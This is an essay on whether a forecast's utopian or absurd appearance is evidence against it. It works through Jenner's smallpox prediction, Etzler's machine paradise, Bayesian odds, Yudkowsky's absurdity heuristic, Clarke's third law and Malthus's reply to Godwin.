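# Does It Count Against a Forecast That It Sounds Utopian?

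## What it means to call a forecast utopian

People call a forecast utopian when the future it describes strikes them as too strange, too good or too complete to be true. The word comes from Thomas More, who in 1516 gave the name Utopia to an imaginary island with an ideal society. In arguments about new technology, people mostly use it as a reason for disbelief. They hear that a medicine will end a disease, or that machines will end poverty, and react before looking at the argument. That first impression is the forecast's utopian appearance. Critics count it against the forecast, while defenders answer that earlier generations would have called anaesthesia, flight or the telephone utopian too. They disagree about whether the impression is evidence of how probable the forecast is.

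In May 1801 the English physician Edward Jenner forecast, in *On the Origin of the Vaccine Inoculation*, that the annihilation of smallpox "must be the final result of this practice", though he gave no date. The practice was inoculation with cowpox, a disease that milkers caught from cows. Dairy workers already half believed that cowpox protected against smallpox, but Jenner kept meeting people who had had cowpox and caught smallpox anyway. He concluded that some of them had had a different eruption, and that others had caught cowpox from old sores whose matter had lost its power to protect. He then put fresh matter from a young woman's infected hand into the arm of a boy named Phipps. Some months later he inoculated the boy with smallpox, and it did not take. He got the same result with a series of other children. By 1801 he reckoned that at least 100,000 people in Britain had received cowpox.

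He was right, though it took a long time. According to the World Health Organization (WHO) in *Statue commemorates smallpox eradication*, the last natural case was found in Somalia on 26 October 1977, and the World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, declared the disease eradicated on 8 May 1980.

The second forecast came from the German-born John Adolphus Etzler, who published *The Paradise within the Reach of All Men, without Labour* in Pittsburgh in 1833. He promised the means of creating a paradise within ten years, where people would have more than enough of everything desirable without working or paying for it. They would level mountains, cross the oceans on floating islands covered with gardens, travel a thousand miles in a day and live far longer than usual. Wind, tides, waves and sunlight would supply the power. Etzler also calculated how fast this would happen, starting with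 an association that had 200,000 to 300,000 dollars. After a year of preparation, one man with the new machinery would do the work of 1,000, worth 200,000 dollars a year at 200 dollars a man. The machinery would also build nine copies of itself each year, so there would be ten establishments in the third year, 100 in the fourth and 1,000 in the fifth, with revenues of 200 million dollars. At that rate, the system would reach the whole world in another five years.

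Henry David Thoreau reviewed Etzler's book for New York's *Democratic Review* in November 1843, under the title *Paradise (To Be) Regained*. He remarked that the ten years had passed with "no signs of Eden yet", which he drily blamed on a lack of funds. Etzler could have answered that the ten years had never started, since they were to begin with the founding of an association, but nearly two centuries later most people still work for a living.

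So the same label fits a forecast that came true and one that didn't, though two hand-picked cases can't show how often either happens. The scepticism Jenner himself mentions was about the vaccine rather than his forecast, and he thought it had nearly vanished by 1801. The heavier doubts about ending the disease altogether came in the 1960s. In 1965 the microbiologist René Dubos called the eradication of microbial disease "a will-o'-the-wisp", a line reprinted in Today in Science History's *René Dubos Quotes*. WHO's own Director-General expected the smallpox campaign to fail. *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems*, an article on the lessons for malaria, repeats the story that he asked for an American to run it so that the Americans would take the blame.

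### Strange, desirable, complete

"Utopian" can mean that a forecast lies far from present experience. Etzler's floating islands fit this description, and so did the end of smallpox in 1801, when nobody had ever seen people wipe out a human disease. The natural objection to such forecasts is that nothing of the kind has happened before. This objection may have some merit, but it can easily turn into the absurdity heuristic, the habit of judging a claim improbable because it differs greatly from what is familiar.

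Calling a forecast utopian can also mean that it predicts something very desirable. Readers may then suspect that the forecaster believes it because he wants it to come true, a tendency psychologists call desirability bias. Etzler expected a related suspicion, that he was after money. In his preface he imagined readers asking why he would give away discoveries worth millions. He replied that millions were too low a price, and that he wanted to see all his fellow men happy, himself included.

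"Utopian" can also mean that a forecast is complete, with many good things arriving together. Jenner promised the end of one disease, while Etzler promised that the same handful of machines would bring the end of labour, new land, fast travel, better health, longer life and greater intelligence. The objection to completeness is that each item can fail separately, so a forecast of all of them needs more to go right than a forecast of any one. This objection applies whether or not the forecast is strange or anyone wishes it to be true.

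A forecast can easily have one of these features without the others. Someone who predicted in 1900 that a single bomb would one day destroy a city was predicting something very strange, but hardly anyone would have called it desirable. In 1985 the Pan American Health Organization set a goal of seeing the region's last polio case by 1990, which the region missed by about eight months. Anyone who forecast success was predicting something highly desirable, but it wasn't especially strange after the eradication of smallpox, and it concerned only one disease. A pessimist who says that a town's factory, school and railway station will all close within five years is predicting something familiar that nobody wants, but he is right only if three separate things happen. "Utopian" is an odd word for that last forecast, but the objection from completeness still applies to it.

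People also confuse whether a promised world will come with whether it would be any good. Thoreau thought the "chief fault" of Etzler's book was that it aimed at gross comfort and pleasure and left out moral reform. Jenner's cause met a similar complaint from a writer who warned of the danger of exterminating smallpox. *Answer to Scepticus*, an anonymous letter of 1804, disputed that warning. Whether or not such complaints are fair, they don't affect whether the forecast is true, which is the question here. A paradise of cranks and crystal palaces could arrive even if it were tedious, and it might never come even if everyone longed for it.

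### Forecasts, scenarios and hopes

A forecast is a claim that something will happen, or that it has some probability of happening. A scenario describes how things could go, and the person offering it need not think it likely. For example, a city can plan for a flood without predicting one. A hope is a wish, and it is not a mistake to hope for something when the odds are a thousand to one against it.

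A plan can move between these over time. *Lessons from the eradication of smallpox* (Henderson and Klepac, 2013) is an interview about the ten-year campaign that D. A. Henderson directed for WHO. At the start, Henderson said, the plan was "little more than a theoretical hope", because the figures on cases were so incomplete. After four or five years the staff began to think that success might be feasible within another three or four, but confidence came only in 1975. The goal stayed the same throughout, so anyone judging the campaign's optimism has to specify the year.

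Dates and conditions matter for the same reason. Jenner's forecast had no date, so nobody could have shown it false in 1850 or 1950. Etzler, to his credit, did name a period, but he tied it to a condition and added that only ignorance, prejudice and dull adherence to custom could be to blame if paradise failed to arrive. A forecaster who adds a clause like that can explain away nearly any failure.

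A capability forecast is a forecast that a device or technique will be able to do a stated thing, for instance that cowpox matter will protect a child from smallpox. A social forecast is about what people and institutions will do with a capability, for instance that governments will pay for vaccination and carry it to every village. Jenner had good evidence for the capability forecast within a few years, but his sentence about annihilation also depended on the social forecast, for which he had much less evidence. Henderson's teams ran into civil war in Ethiopia and Somali officials who refused to report cases until they had an epidemic. Part of the delay was technical, though. Henderson thought a heat-stable vaccine was even more critical than tracking outbreaks, and a practical way to manufacture one dates only from the 1950s.

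Thoreau made much the same distinction about Etzler's scheme. He saw two main difficulties, getting the machinery to work and getting people to apply themselves to it, and he judged the second "infinitely harder", enough to stretch ten years to ten thousand. Etzler expected that if private owners got hold of the machines, the price of labour would sink almost to nothing and violence would follow, so he wanted an association open to rich and poor. But he assumed people would be willing to join once they understood the sums.

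### Probability in plain words

A country doctor in the 1790s who has heard the dairy workers' story about cowpox, but has also met patients who caught smallpox after having cowpox, might give the story one chance in ten. That is his prior probability, the probability he gives a claim before he considers the evidence in question. He then learns that the boy Phipps resisted smallpox. This is evidence for the story, because he would expect it more if cowpox protects than if it doesn't. It isn't proof, since one boy might resist for some other reason. The series of children who came next was harder to explain in other ways. How much a piece of evidence should change his estimate depends on its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

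One common source of priors is the base rate, the share of similar past cases in which the predicted thing happened. When the World Health Assembly debated the plan to eradicate smallpox in 1966, the base rate for eradicating a disease was zero out of four, because earlier attempts against hookworm, yellow fever, yaws and malaria had failed or were failing. The malaria campaign alone would cost more than 2.5 billion dollars. Given that record, it is not surprising that the delegates argued for three days and that the plan got 60 votes when it needed 58.

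The set of past cases to which someone compares a forecast is its reference class, and in 1966 a forecast that smallpox would be eradicated had more than one. A doubter could point to worldwide eradication campaigns, none of which had succeeded, and a supporter could point to attempts to rid a single country of smallpox, many of which had. Henderson and Klepac report that by 1967 the disease was endemic in only 31 countries. Neither class is obviously the right one. The first groups smallpox with very different diseases, while the second leaves out the difficulty of eliminating it everywhere at once. Disputes over utopian forecasts are often disagreements about which reference class to use, even when nobody describes them that way.

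### The objection and the reply

In its plainest form the objection runs:

1. This forecast looks utopian.
2. Most forecasts that looked utopian have turned out false.
3. Therefore this forecast is probably false.

The second premise is a claim about a base rate. To check it, someone would have to decide which meaning of "utopian" puts a forecast in the class, and then count. Even if the count came out as the objector expects, the conclusion would hold only for a person who knew nothing else about the forecast, which was not true of anyone who had read Jenner's results.

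The usual reply is the argument from past observers, for which the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke's third law, that any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from magic, has become the slogan:

1. People of the past would have found much of today's technology utopian or magical.
2. That technology exists, so the impression would have misled them.
3. Our own impressions of the future are no more reliable than theirs.
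4. Therefore a forecast's utopian appearance proves little about whether it is true.

Etzler made the same argument in 1833, long before Clarke. He wrote that the ancients had the same mental faculties as the moderns, yet lived for thousands of years without modern comforts, always supposing that they had reached the summit of human perfection. He added that people who offered new truths had been taken for insane. When people asked why nobody already used the wind on the scale he proposed, he replied that millions had watched boiling water lift a lid every day, yet steam power had come only recently.

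All of that may be correct, but it doesn't support Etzler's forecast of floating islands, because it concerns only the impression the forecast makes. Jenner could have used the same argument, so it can't distinguish a forecast like his from one like Etzler's. That requires looking at the particulars, which Thoreau did, for all his jokes. He noticed that Etzler had used averages for the wind and the tide but the extreme height for the waves, which made the waves a hundred times stronger than the wind that raises them. This is an error in the calculation, and it would be one even if nobody found the forecast utopian.

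## How far a utopian appearance can shift the odds

Anyone who thinks that a utopian appearance counts against a forecast should be able to say roughly how much. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for changing a probability in the light of evidence, gives a way to do it, and it is easiest to use with odds. A claim with a probability of 10% has odds of 1 to 9, or one chance of being true for every nine of being false. To take account of a piece of evidence, multiply those odds by its likelihood ratio:

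odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

*Introduction to Bayes' rule* (Yudkowsky, 2016) illustrates this with a medical test. One patient in five is sick, so the odds of sickness are 1 to 4. The test comes back positive for 90% of sick patients and 30% of healthy ones, which makes the likelihood ratio 3. A positive result therefore changes the odds to 3 to 4. This more than doubles the probability of sickness, from 20% to about 43%, but the patient is still more likely to be healthy than sick.

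For a forecast, the "test" is whether it looks utopian, so the ratio is the chance that a true forecast looks utopian divided by the chance that a false one does. If the two chances are equal, the ratio is 1 and looking utopian doesn't change the odds. Looking utopian counts against a forecast only if false forecasts look utopian more often than true ones.

### A hundred years or two

Suppose a listener gives a forecast about life a century from now a 10% probability before she knows whether it looks utopian. Suppose also that 80% of true forecasts over such a span look utopian, as do 90% of false ones. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 divided by 0.9, or about 0.89. When she learns that the forecast looks utopian, her odds fall from 1:9 to about 1:10, and her probability falls from 10% to about 9.0%.

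Suppose the forecast is about the next two years, again with a 10% prior, but this time only 10% of true forecasts look utopian, against 50% of false ones. The ratio is 0.2, so the odds fall to 1 to 45 and the probability drops to about 2.2%. All four of these chances are illustrative. Measuring them would require recording people's first reactions to many forecasts before anyone knew how the forecasts would turn out.

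A forecast's horizon matters. Most of what people will be using in two years is already on sale or in testing, so a true two-year forecast usually describes something fairly dull, while a true forecast for a century ahead is likely to sound strange. Yudkowsky argued in *Why is the Future So Absurd?* (2007) that technology and society have regularly changed at a rate that would have seemed impossible a few decades earlier. He thought people miss this because hindsight makes the past look like steady progress toward a normal present.

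Predictions about technology also go wrong more easily on timing than on feasibility. *Futurism's Track Record*, a post based on its author's reading of old predictions rather than a systematic survey, gives the impression that educated opinion almost always underestimates what will become feasible, while futurists are often too optimistic about when. If that is right, a forecast of a new machine can deserve a heavy discount if it promises the machine within two years, but hardly any if it allows a century.

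The fact that most utopian-looking forecasts have turned out false counts against them only if sober-looking forecasts fail less often. In the century example, 91% of utopian-looking forecasts fail, compared with 90% of all forecasts. Sober-looking forecasts do better. Out of 1,000 forecasts, 100 would be true, and 20 of those would look sober, along with 90 of the 900 false ones, so a sober-looking forecast has a probability of about 18%. With these numbers, a sober look raises a forecast's probability much more than a utopian look lowers it, because nearly all forecasts about the next century look utopian and the exceptions are more informative.

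### Counting the same strangeness twice

Suppose a company forecasts that a pill preventing all tooth decay for life will be on sale within two years. A dentist gives this a 10% chance because nothing like it has ever existed. Then she reflects that it sounds utopian, multiplies the odds by the ratio of 0.2, and arrives at 2.2%. This counts the pill's strangeness twice, because it was already her reason for starting as low as 10%. If she had ignored it at first, she might have started at 36%, and applying the ratio once would have brought her down to 10%.

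She can't tell from the arithmetic that she has discounted twice for the same strangeness. Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, a page from a website of mathematical explanations, points out that taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so every piece of evidence adds or subtracts a fixed amount. A third discount for the same strangeness would subtract as much as the second did and leave her at about 0.4%. A delegate debating smallpox in 1966 would have counted one fact twice if he had begun with the record of failed campaigns and then marked the plan down again because nobody had ever eradicated a disease.

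The other error is to keep the discount after checking the argument. This is a mistake because of what statisticians call screening off, which Yudkowsky explains in *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007) with a garden sprinkler that runs for 10% of the night. When the sprinkler is running, the pavement is slippery with a probability of 90%. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the probability of a slippery pavement at 9%. Someone who also knows that the sprinkler is running should put it at 90%. The night mattered only as a clue to whether the sprinkler was running, so knowing that it is running screens off the night, meaning that the night no longer changes the probability.

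Yudkowsky applies the idea to authority. A famous geologist and a teenage delinquent each make a surprising claim about rocks, and a listener gives the geologist's claim a 90% chance of being true and the delinquent's 10%. If both then make equally good technical cases that the listener can follow, with references that check out, the geologist should keep only a slight advantage, because his fame was mostly evidence that a good case existed.

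A utopian appearance works in much the same way. The dentist distrusts the pill because promises of this sort often rest on an untested compound or a miscalculation. If she reads the trials and finds them sound, she can no longer distrust the pill just because such problems are common. If she does find a mistake, as Thoreau did in Etzler's figures for the waves, she has a better reason to disbelieve the promise than its utopian appearance.

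In practice the screening is incomplete. Yudkowsky concedes that a good authority is more likely to know of counterevidence that the argument leaves out, and a commenter on his post adds that people usually present only a fraction of what convinced them. A single flaw can also invalidate an argument, and a reader who checks only half of the argument may miss it. So a partial check should remove only part of the discount.

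People disagree about how much a forecast's utopian appearance should shift the odds. Two commenters debated a similar question under *Formalizing the “AI x-risk is unlikely because it is ridiculous” argument*, a post about fears that artificial intelligence could wipe out humanity. The first said that gut reactions should add little once we have considered the technical arguments, and are more useful for deciding whether to look at the details at all. The second replied that this overrates arguments, since the Marxist case for the collapse of capitalism had probably seemed strong too. That is a fair warning, but it applies to sober forecasts as well. To justify an extra discount for utopian ones, the second commenter would have to show that their errors are harder to find.

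### Yudkowsky's absurdity heuristic

The best-known criticism of first impressions of this kind is Yudkowsky's *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias* (2007). He describes the absurdity heuristic as the mirror image of the representativeness heuristic, the habit of judging something's probability by its resemblance to a typical case. He grants that doubting what looks strange is often sensible, since the vast majority of objects don't fall upwards. *Absurdity heuristic*, an entry on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning, calls it "normally very useful" for detecting nonsense. Yudkowsky criticizes the heuristic for misleading people in three situations.

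In the first case, someone knows the underlying laws and can do the calculation. A person who can calculate how fast a helium balloon rises should trust the result, even though an object falling upwards seems odd. Yudkowsky's historical example is the radio pioneer Lee de Forest. In a 1913 fraud case, his accusers cited his "absurd" claim that radio would carry the human voice across the Atlantic before many years.

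In the second, broader situation, the overriding information is abstract but isn't a law of nature. Yudkowsky mentions studies that, by his account, found no benefit from extra spending on medicine. A reader may have good reasons to doubt those studies, but if his only reason is that medicine cures people, so the result must be absurd, he is putting his impression ahead of the data.

The third matters most for long-range forecasts. Sometimes the surface features of a process are too unstable for resemblance to be any guide, and Yudkowsky thinks this is true of the future over intervals of about fifty years. But he thinks deep laws still limit what can happen. No event of the twentieth century, he says, broke the law of conservation of energy, which physicists already knew in 1850. A commenter objected that nuclear reactions do break the law as people understood it in the 1850s, and that it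 survives because physicists now count mass as a form of energy. So even a deep law may need some revision, but it is still a much better guide than what looks normal.

Yudkowsky ends with the stronger claim that the absurdity heuristic has done "worse than maximum entropy" over the last few centuries, and that people would have been better off admitting they didn't know. Maximum entropy here means spreading probability evenly over the possible answers, such as 50% each for yes and no.

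### What a wrong dismissal costs

To test that claim, we need a way to score probabilities. The logarithmic score takes the probability that a forecaster gave to what actually happened, and then its natural logarithm. A forecaster who was certain and right scores zero, and the more negative the total, the worse the forecasts. Take ten utopian-looking claims and three people, each of whom gives the same probability to every claim:

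| Probability given to each claim | Score if one of the ten is true | Score if none is true |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −4.70 | −0.10 |
| 10% | −3.25 | −1.05 |
| 50% | −6.93 | −6.93 |

If one of the ten claims comes true, the person who said 1% does clearly worse than the one who said 10%, even though he was right to doubt the other nine. Of his total loss of 4.70, 4.61 comes from the claim that came true. Compared with a forecast of 10%, his 1% reduces his loss by less than one point across the nine false claims but adds 2.3 points on the true one.

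A forecast of 1% can still be better than one of 10%. The two people score equally when about 4% of such claims come true, and the more dismissive one scores higher when fewer do. So 1% would score better than 10% in the two-year example above, where utopian-looking forecasts had a probability of 2.2%, but worse in the century example, where the probability was 9.0%.

The person who says 50% does worst in the table, which is awkward for Yudkowsky. Saying 1% becomes worse than saying 50% only when more than about 15% of the dismissed claims come true. Yudkowsky's evidence doesn't show that this many did. He points out that the twentieth century was full of events that would have looked absurd in the nineteenth, but as one of his commenters replied, that is a highly self-selected sample. It leaves out all the absurd-looking things that didn't happen.

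In the psychologist Philip Tetlock's 2005 study of 284 experts, about 15% of the events they gave little or no chance did happen, according to a review of his later book *Superforecasting*. That is almost exactly the break-even rate, though probably by coincidence. The experts mostly made geopolitical forecasts over one, three or five years, and an event can seem very unlikely without seeming absurd. Tetlock and his co-authors also complain in *Long range subjective probability* that reviewers often exaggerated how badly the experts had done.

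Records of longer-range predictions don't settle the question either. *The track record of futurists seems fine* (Karnofsky 2022) reports that about half of Isaac Asimov's scored predictions and about 35% of Robert Heinlein's came true. In a review summarised in *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy*, the software engineer Dan Luu judges futurists' record to be quite bad. Neither review shows how many of the predictions that people found absurd at the time came true.

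The claim that the heuristic did worse than admitting ignorance also depends on how someone divides up the possibilities. Someone who knows nothing about whether a given invention will exist by 2100 may say 50%. If he asks instead which of a thousand rival inventions will dominate by then, spreading his probability evenly gives each of them 0.1%, which is lower than the dismissive 1%.

Yudkowsky's argument is stronger if "absurd" means impossible. Someone who gives a claim no chance gets an infinitely bad score if it comes true, however many other claims he was right about. Even giving every claim one chance in a million scores worse than giving every claim 50% once about one in twenty comes true. So the argument holds against people who rule things out completely, but he hasn't shown that it is a mistake to lower a probability somewhat because a forecast looks absurd.

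### Scott Alexander and the city in a line

A reader accused the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander of absurdity bias after he wrote a post mocking Neom, a development in Saudi Arabia whose centrepiece, The Line, was to be a pair of skyscrapers about 170 kilometres long. His main argument was that the plan was absurd. In *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition*, he replies that every argument eventually ends in a judgement of that kind.

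Suppose he had calculated that the city would cost ten times its budget. He would be assuming that the Saudis can't build ten times more cheaply than everyone else. He could check this against construction costs in Saudi Arabia, but then he would be assuming that they haven't secretly developed some amazing building technology, only because such a conspiracy is absurd. He could go on questioning assumptions forever, so at some point he has to trust a judgement without explaining it.

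Alexander is right about the regress, but it matters where it stops. "They can't build ten times more cheaply than everyone else" is a much narrower judgement than "a city like that is absurd". A long record of building costs supports it, and an opponent can see exactly what he would have to disprove. With each step of the regress, the judgement depends less on a bare impression.

Alexander suggests that writers stop at the first level where their audience agrees. He thinks it was fine to call Neom absurd to readers who already thought so, but he has no patience with sceptics who laughed at a book of supposed evidence for extrasensory perception, since its readers were looking for real counterarguments. He worries that readers who already doubted Neom would take his post as further evidence against it. This would again be double counting, now across several people, because his opinion rested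 on the same first impression as theirs.

Thinking alone is harder because no one else is there to object. Alexander accepts Yudkowsky's three cases, but says they mostly help when someone else has already supplied facts that contradict the impression, and don't tell a person when to look for such facts. He offers what he calls parts of a mediocre answer. One is to practise making predictions and keep score. Someone who gives events a 1% chance and sees a third of them happen is dismissing claims too early. Another is to reconsider when a trusted person asks, which Alexander finds a little cowardly but better than what nearly everyone does. He also recommends occasionally checking something in depth even when it seems certain, in the hope that if enough people do this, someone will catch the mistakes.

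Alexander's last suggestion is to ask why the claim came up. Nobody needs to investigate whether a random number between one and a million will be 282,058, because nothing has singled that number out. Neom deserved some attention because a government was prepared to spend 500 billion dollars on it, so anyone who dismissed the project had to explain why a government would do that. His explanation was a megalomaniac ruler surrounded by people afraid to disagree. He admits that this is uncomfortably close to attacking people's motives instead of their arguments, a method he says always fails.

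How claims reach people can also make a utopian appearance informative when it otherwise wouldn't be. *Formalizing the “AI x-risk is unlikely because it is ridiculous” argument* makes this point about ideas from science fiction, since bad ideas that are also dull seldom reach anyone. Suppose there are 100 exciting forecasts and 100 dull ones, and ten of each are true. Newspapers report all the exciting ones and all the true ones, but only ten of the 90 that are both dull and false. Half of the dull forecasts that readers see will then come true, but only a tenth of the exciting ones. Readers would be right to trust the dull ones more, even though exciting and dull forecasts are equally likely to be true in the full set of 200.

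Neom has gone roughly as Alexander expected. Martin (2026), in *Saudi's NEOM halts work on The Line until after 2030*, reports that the company has put off further work on the skyscrapers until after 2030 and is redesigning them. Its executives once expected 1.5 million residents by the end of the decade, and the target is now at most 100,000. Among the causes, Martin lists budget deficits, disappointing foreign investment and doubts about whether some of the projects were feasible. These are the kind of problems Alexander would have found if he had done the cost calculation.

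## Clarke's third law and the argument from past observers

Defenders of a forecast often quote Clarke's third law, about advanced technology and magic, as a short version of the argument from past observers. Clarke believed something similar, but he first published the law in a letter about UFOs.

### Where the three laws came from

Clarke's first law is that a distinguished but elderly scientist who calls something possible is almost certainly right, but one who calls something impossible is very probably wrong. He stated it in "Hazards of Prophecy: The Failure of Imagination", a chapter of his 1962 book *Profiles of the Future*. He defined "elderly" as over thirty in physics, mathematics and astronautics. His second law, that people can find the limits of the possible only by going slightly beyond them, was originally an ordinary sentence in the same chapter. According to The Encyclopedia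 of Science Fiction's *Clarke's Laws*, it became a law when the French translation called it one.

People often cite the 1962 book for the third law as well, but the law isn't there. *Crowdsourcing Clarke's Third Law* (2014), a post on the blog Why Evolution Is True, describes a search of the book that failed to find it. A reader of the blog then pointed to a letter in *Science* of 19 January 1968, in which Clarke offered the law as a contribution to a discussion of UFOs. Clarke added that interstellar travel would be fairly simple engineering within two or three centuries of controlled nuclear fusion. He thought the real mystery was why no genuine UFOs had turned up. In that discussion, the visitors would have the advanced technology, and we would be unable to tell it from magic.

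The blog post *August 9th 1969 Arthur C Clarke claims if an elderly but distinguished* (2018) excerpts an article of that date in which all three laws already appear together. Clarke didn't add the third law to his own book until the 1973 revision, in a footnote where he also accepted the French numbering. He wrote that he would stop at three because three laws had been good enough for Newton.

### Failures of nerve and failures of imagination

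Clarke's account of the two ways experts wrongly call things impossible is more useful than the slogans. In a failure of nerve, the expert has all the relevant facts but can't see that they point to an inescapable conclusion. In a failure of imagination, he handles the known facts correctly but doesn't allow for vital ones that are still undiscovered.

Most of Clarke's examples of failures of nerve come from flight and rocketry, including the astronomer Simon Newcomb's supposed proof that aeroplanes were impossible. In 1941 another astronomer, J. W. Campbell, calculated that a rocket would need a take-off weight of a million tons to carry one pound to the Moon and back. Clarke put the correct figure, with the fuels of his own day, at very roughly one ton. Campbell's arithmetic was correct, but he assumed a wasteful path and an acceleration so low that the rocket burned most of its fuel working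 against the Earth's gravity. Clarke compares this to calculating a car's performance with the brakes on. The rocket pioneer Robert Goddard had published better figures years earlier.

One of Clarke's examples of a failure of imagination is the philosopher Auguste Comte, who declared in 1835 that we could never know what the stars are made of. Astronomers later found out with the spectroscope, which identifies chemical elements from their light. Clarke doesn't blame Comte, because nobody could have imagined it.

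Only a failure of nerve can be detected at the time. A sceptical reader of Campbell in 1941 could have checked his claim against Goddard's work, but no such work existed for a sceptical reader of Comte in 1835, who could only have reserved some probability for discoveries that nobody could yet describe.

Clarke then applies the distinction to machines. He thinks Archimedes, Leonardo, Galileo and Benjamin Franklin would all have understood a diesel engine or a helicopter once they got over the workmanship. A television or a nuclear reactor would have baffled them, because it depends on things nobody had yet discovered. His best example is uranium. A scientist in 1890 would have called it magic if he were told that two pieces of a certain metal do nothing while apart, but release as much energy as ten thousand tons of coal when suddenly brought together. He would have had a good reason, since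 energy has to come from somewhere and he could rule out every source he knew of.

So Clarke had good grounds for saying that a forecast can look like magic and still be true. But he also made the stronger claim that calling a project fantastic is no argument against it, because most of what had happened in the previous fifty years had been fantastic. Like Yudkowsky's evidence from the twentieth century, this leaves out all the fantastic ideas that came to nothing. Clarke himself didn't treat all fantastic ideas alike, since he contrasted the electric light bulb with "some wild-and-woolly dream like perpetual motion".

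Isaac Asimov, another science fiction writer, proposed an exception to Clarke's first law in February 1977. He argued that if the public rallies with great fervour and emotion around an idea that distinguished but elderly scientists denounce, the scientists are probably right. *Asimov's Corollary* (2025) quotes his explanation that people believe what comforts them. The blog post applies the exception to the claims that vaccines cause autism, that mobile phones cause cancer and that climate change is a hoax. Scientists are right to reject all three, but only the claim about climate change is at all comforting, so fear can evidently produce the same fervour.

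Neither Clarke nor Asimov tested his law properly. According to the 1969 article, Clarke confirmed his first law by counting the distinguished astronomers who had "proved" before the war that space flight was impossible. That was presumably a joke, because he counted only people he already knew to be wrong. Asimov's corollary gives no guidance when experts are promoting the forecast, as Jenner was, or when the public has never heard of it.

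### What the third law implies

By Clarke's third law, people who don't understand a sufficiently advanced technology can't tell it from magic. It doesn't follow that whatever looks like magic is advanced technology, because conjuring tricks, frauds and honest mistakes can look like magic too. The well-known joke that any technology distinguishable from magic is insufficiently advanced does follow from the law, but it gives no reason to think that any particular magical-looking thing exists.

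Jerry Coyne, who wrote Why Evolution Is True, wanted the quotation for a book that dealt with arguments about God. Atheists use the law to argue that a spectacular miracle could be the work of aliens with very good machines. By their reasoning, a magical appearance doesn't show whether something is magic or technology.

The Canadian science fiction writer Robert J. Sawyer thinks the law is "flat out wrong". He argues in *Looking Forward* that magic breaks laws of physics, such as the conservation of mass and energy, and that no technology can do that. But Clarke claimed only that an observer can't tell technology from magic, not that they are the same thing. The scientist of 1890 believes that the uranium would break the conservation of energy because he can't know about a source of energy that nobody has discovered. Sawyer's objection is more useful to someone who does understand where a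 machine's energy comes from. He can check whether the machine would put out more energy than its source supplies, and if it would, he can reject it however advanced its inventor says it is.

### The visitor from 1750

Tim Urban gives the most vivid version of the argument from past observers in *The AI Revolution* (2015, republished by Gizmodo Australia). He imagines bringing a man from 1750 to 2015. The man sees cars, watches sport being played a thousand miles away, hears a concert from fifty years earlier and talks face to face with someone across the country. Urban thinks the shock might kill him. If the man then went home and fetched someone from 1500, his guest would be impressed but survive. He would have to go back to about 12,000 BC to find someone whom the sights of 1750 would kill.

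The visitor example shows that people of the past would have found our technology incredible and would have been wrong to disbelieve it. Urban then argues that our own impressions are no better. He says we expect the next thirty years to bring as much change as the last thirty, when we should expect the pace to increase. We also judge the pace by the last few years, which may have been unusually slow. And when a forecast contradicts our own experience, we assume that the forecaster is naive. His example is the claim that people might live to 250 or never die. He admits that everyone in the past has died, "but no one flew aeroplanes before aeroplanes were invented either".

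If all this is correct, it shows that our disbelief is weak evidence against a forecast. Urban makes the much stronger claim that our disbelief is probably wrong. The first aeroplane had no precedent, but neither would a perpetual-motion machine, which nobody has ever built, so the lack of a precedent doesn't help us tell which inventions will succeed.

In Urban's story, the man from 1750 sees only the marvels that came true. Suppose instead that he stays in 1750 and reads descriptions of 100 marvels, ten of which will exist by 2015, and that all 100 astonish him equally. He will be wrong ten times if he rejects them all, and ninety times if he accepts them all because astonishment has misled people before. His astonishment can't help him pick out the ten, so each marvel still has the one chance in ten it had before he started reading.

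Urban also argues that progress accelerates, a claim he takes from the futurist Ray Kurzweil. Kurzweil estimates that the years from 2000 to 2014 brought as much progress as the whole twentieth century, and that the same amount would come again by 2021. If that is right, Urban writes, we could be as stunned by the world of 2030 as the man from 1750 was by the world of 2015. This argument at least concerns the future directly, although there is no agreed unit for measuring progress. The time traveller story adds no support to it.

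In *The Intelligence Age* (2024), Sam Altman, who runs the AI company OpenAI, uses the same idea when he predicts that within twenty years or so people will have powers that "would have seemed like magic to our grandparents". This could hardly turn out false, since much of what we do already would have seemed like magic to them. Altman acknowledges that the phenomenon isn't new. His riskier claims are that it will speed up and that machines far more intelligent than people may arrive within "a few thousand days". Three thousand days from the essay's date would be December 2032. The comparison with our grandparents gives readers no reason to believe that timeline.

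In the 1930s P. E. Cleator, the founder of the British Interplanetary Society, asked readers of his book on space flight to remember that people had once thought aeroplanes impossible. The astronomer Richard van der Riet Woolley replied in *Nature* in March 1936 that such an analogy may be misleading, and that he believed this one was. Clarke enjoys telling this story because Woolley called space travel "utter bilge" twenty years later, shortly before the first satellite went up. Woolley was badly wrong about rockets, but he was right that the analogy proved nothing, since an inventor of a perpetual-motion machine could have made the same appeal. Whether a rocket could reach orbit depended on its fuel and weight, and the Wright brothers' success had no bearing on either.

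### Malthus's watch

The English economist Thomas Malthus answered the argument in 1798, before either Etzler or Clarke used it. He was replying to the philosopher William Godwin, who had suggested that human life might be prolonged indefinitely. Godwin thought it unphilosophical (roughly, unscientific) to conclude that a power is beyond the human mind merely because we have never observed it.

Malthus, in *An Essay on the Principle of Population*, replied that a philosophical conjecture has to start from some indication in what we already observe. Without one, it is no better than the pronouncements of Mr Brothers, a self-proclaimed prophet of the day. If someone told him that people would eventually have eyes and hands behind them as well as in front, Malthus would admit these would be useful, but he wouldn't believe the prediction, because he saw no sign of such a change in the past. If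 the lack of any such sign isn't a valid objection, he says, all conjectures are equally good.

He then considers the reply that many discoveries have been totally unexpected. He grants this, but says that anyone who had predicted them without any indication from past facts should be called a prophet rather than a philosopher. He also gives little weight to how much modern inventions would have amazed the Europeans of Achilles's time, since people who don't know a machine's powers can't guess what it will do. "A watch would strike a savage with as much surprise as a perpetual motion," he writes, yet watches are everywhere, while even the cleverest people who have tried to achieve perpetual motion have failed.

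The main flaw in the argument from past observers is that it uses the ancient observer's surprise at the watch as a reason to take our own surprise less seriously, even though he would have been right to be surprised by the perpetual-motion machine. The astronomer Carl Sagan made a similar point about ridicule when he said that people laughed at Columbus and the Wright brothers, but also at Bozo the Clown.

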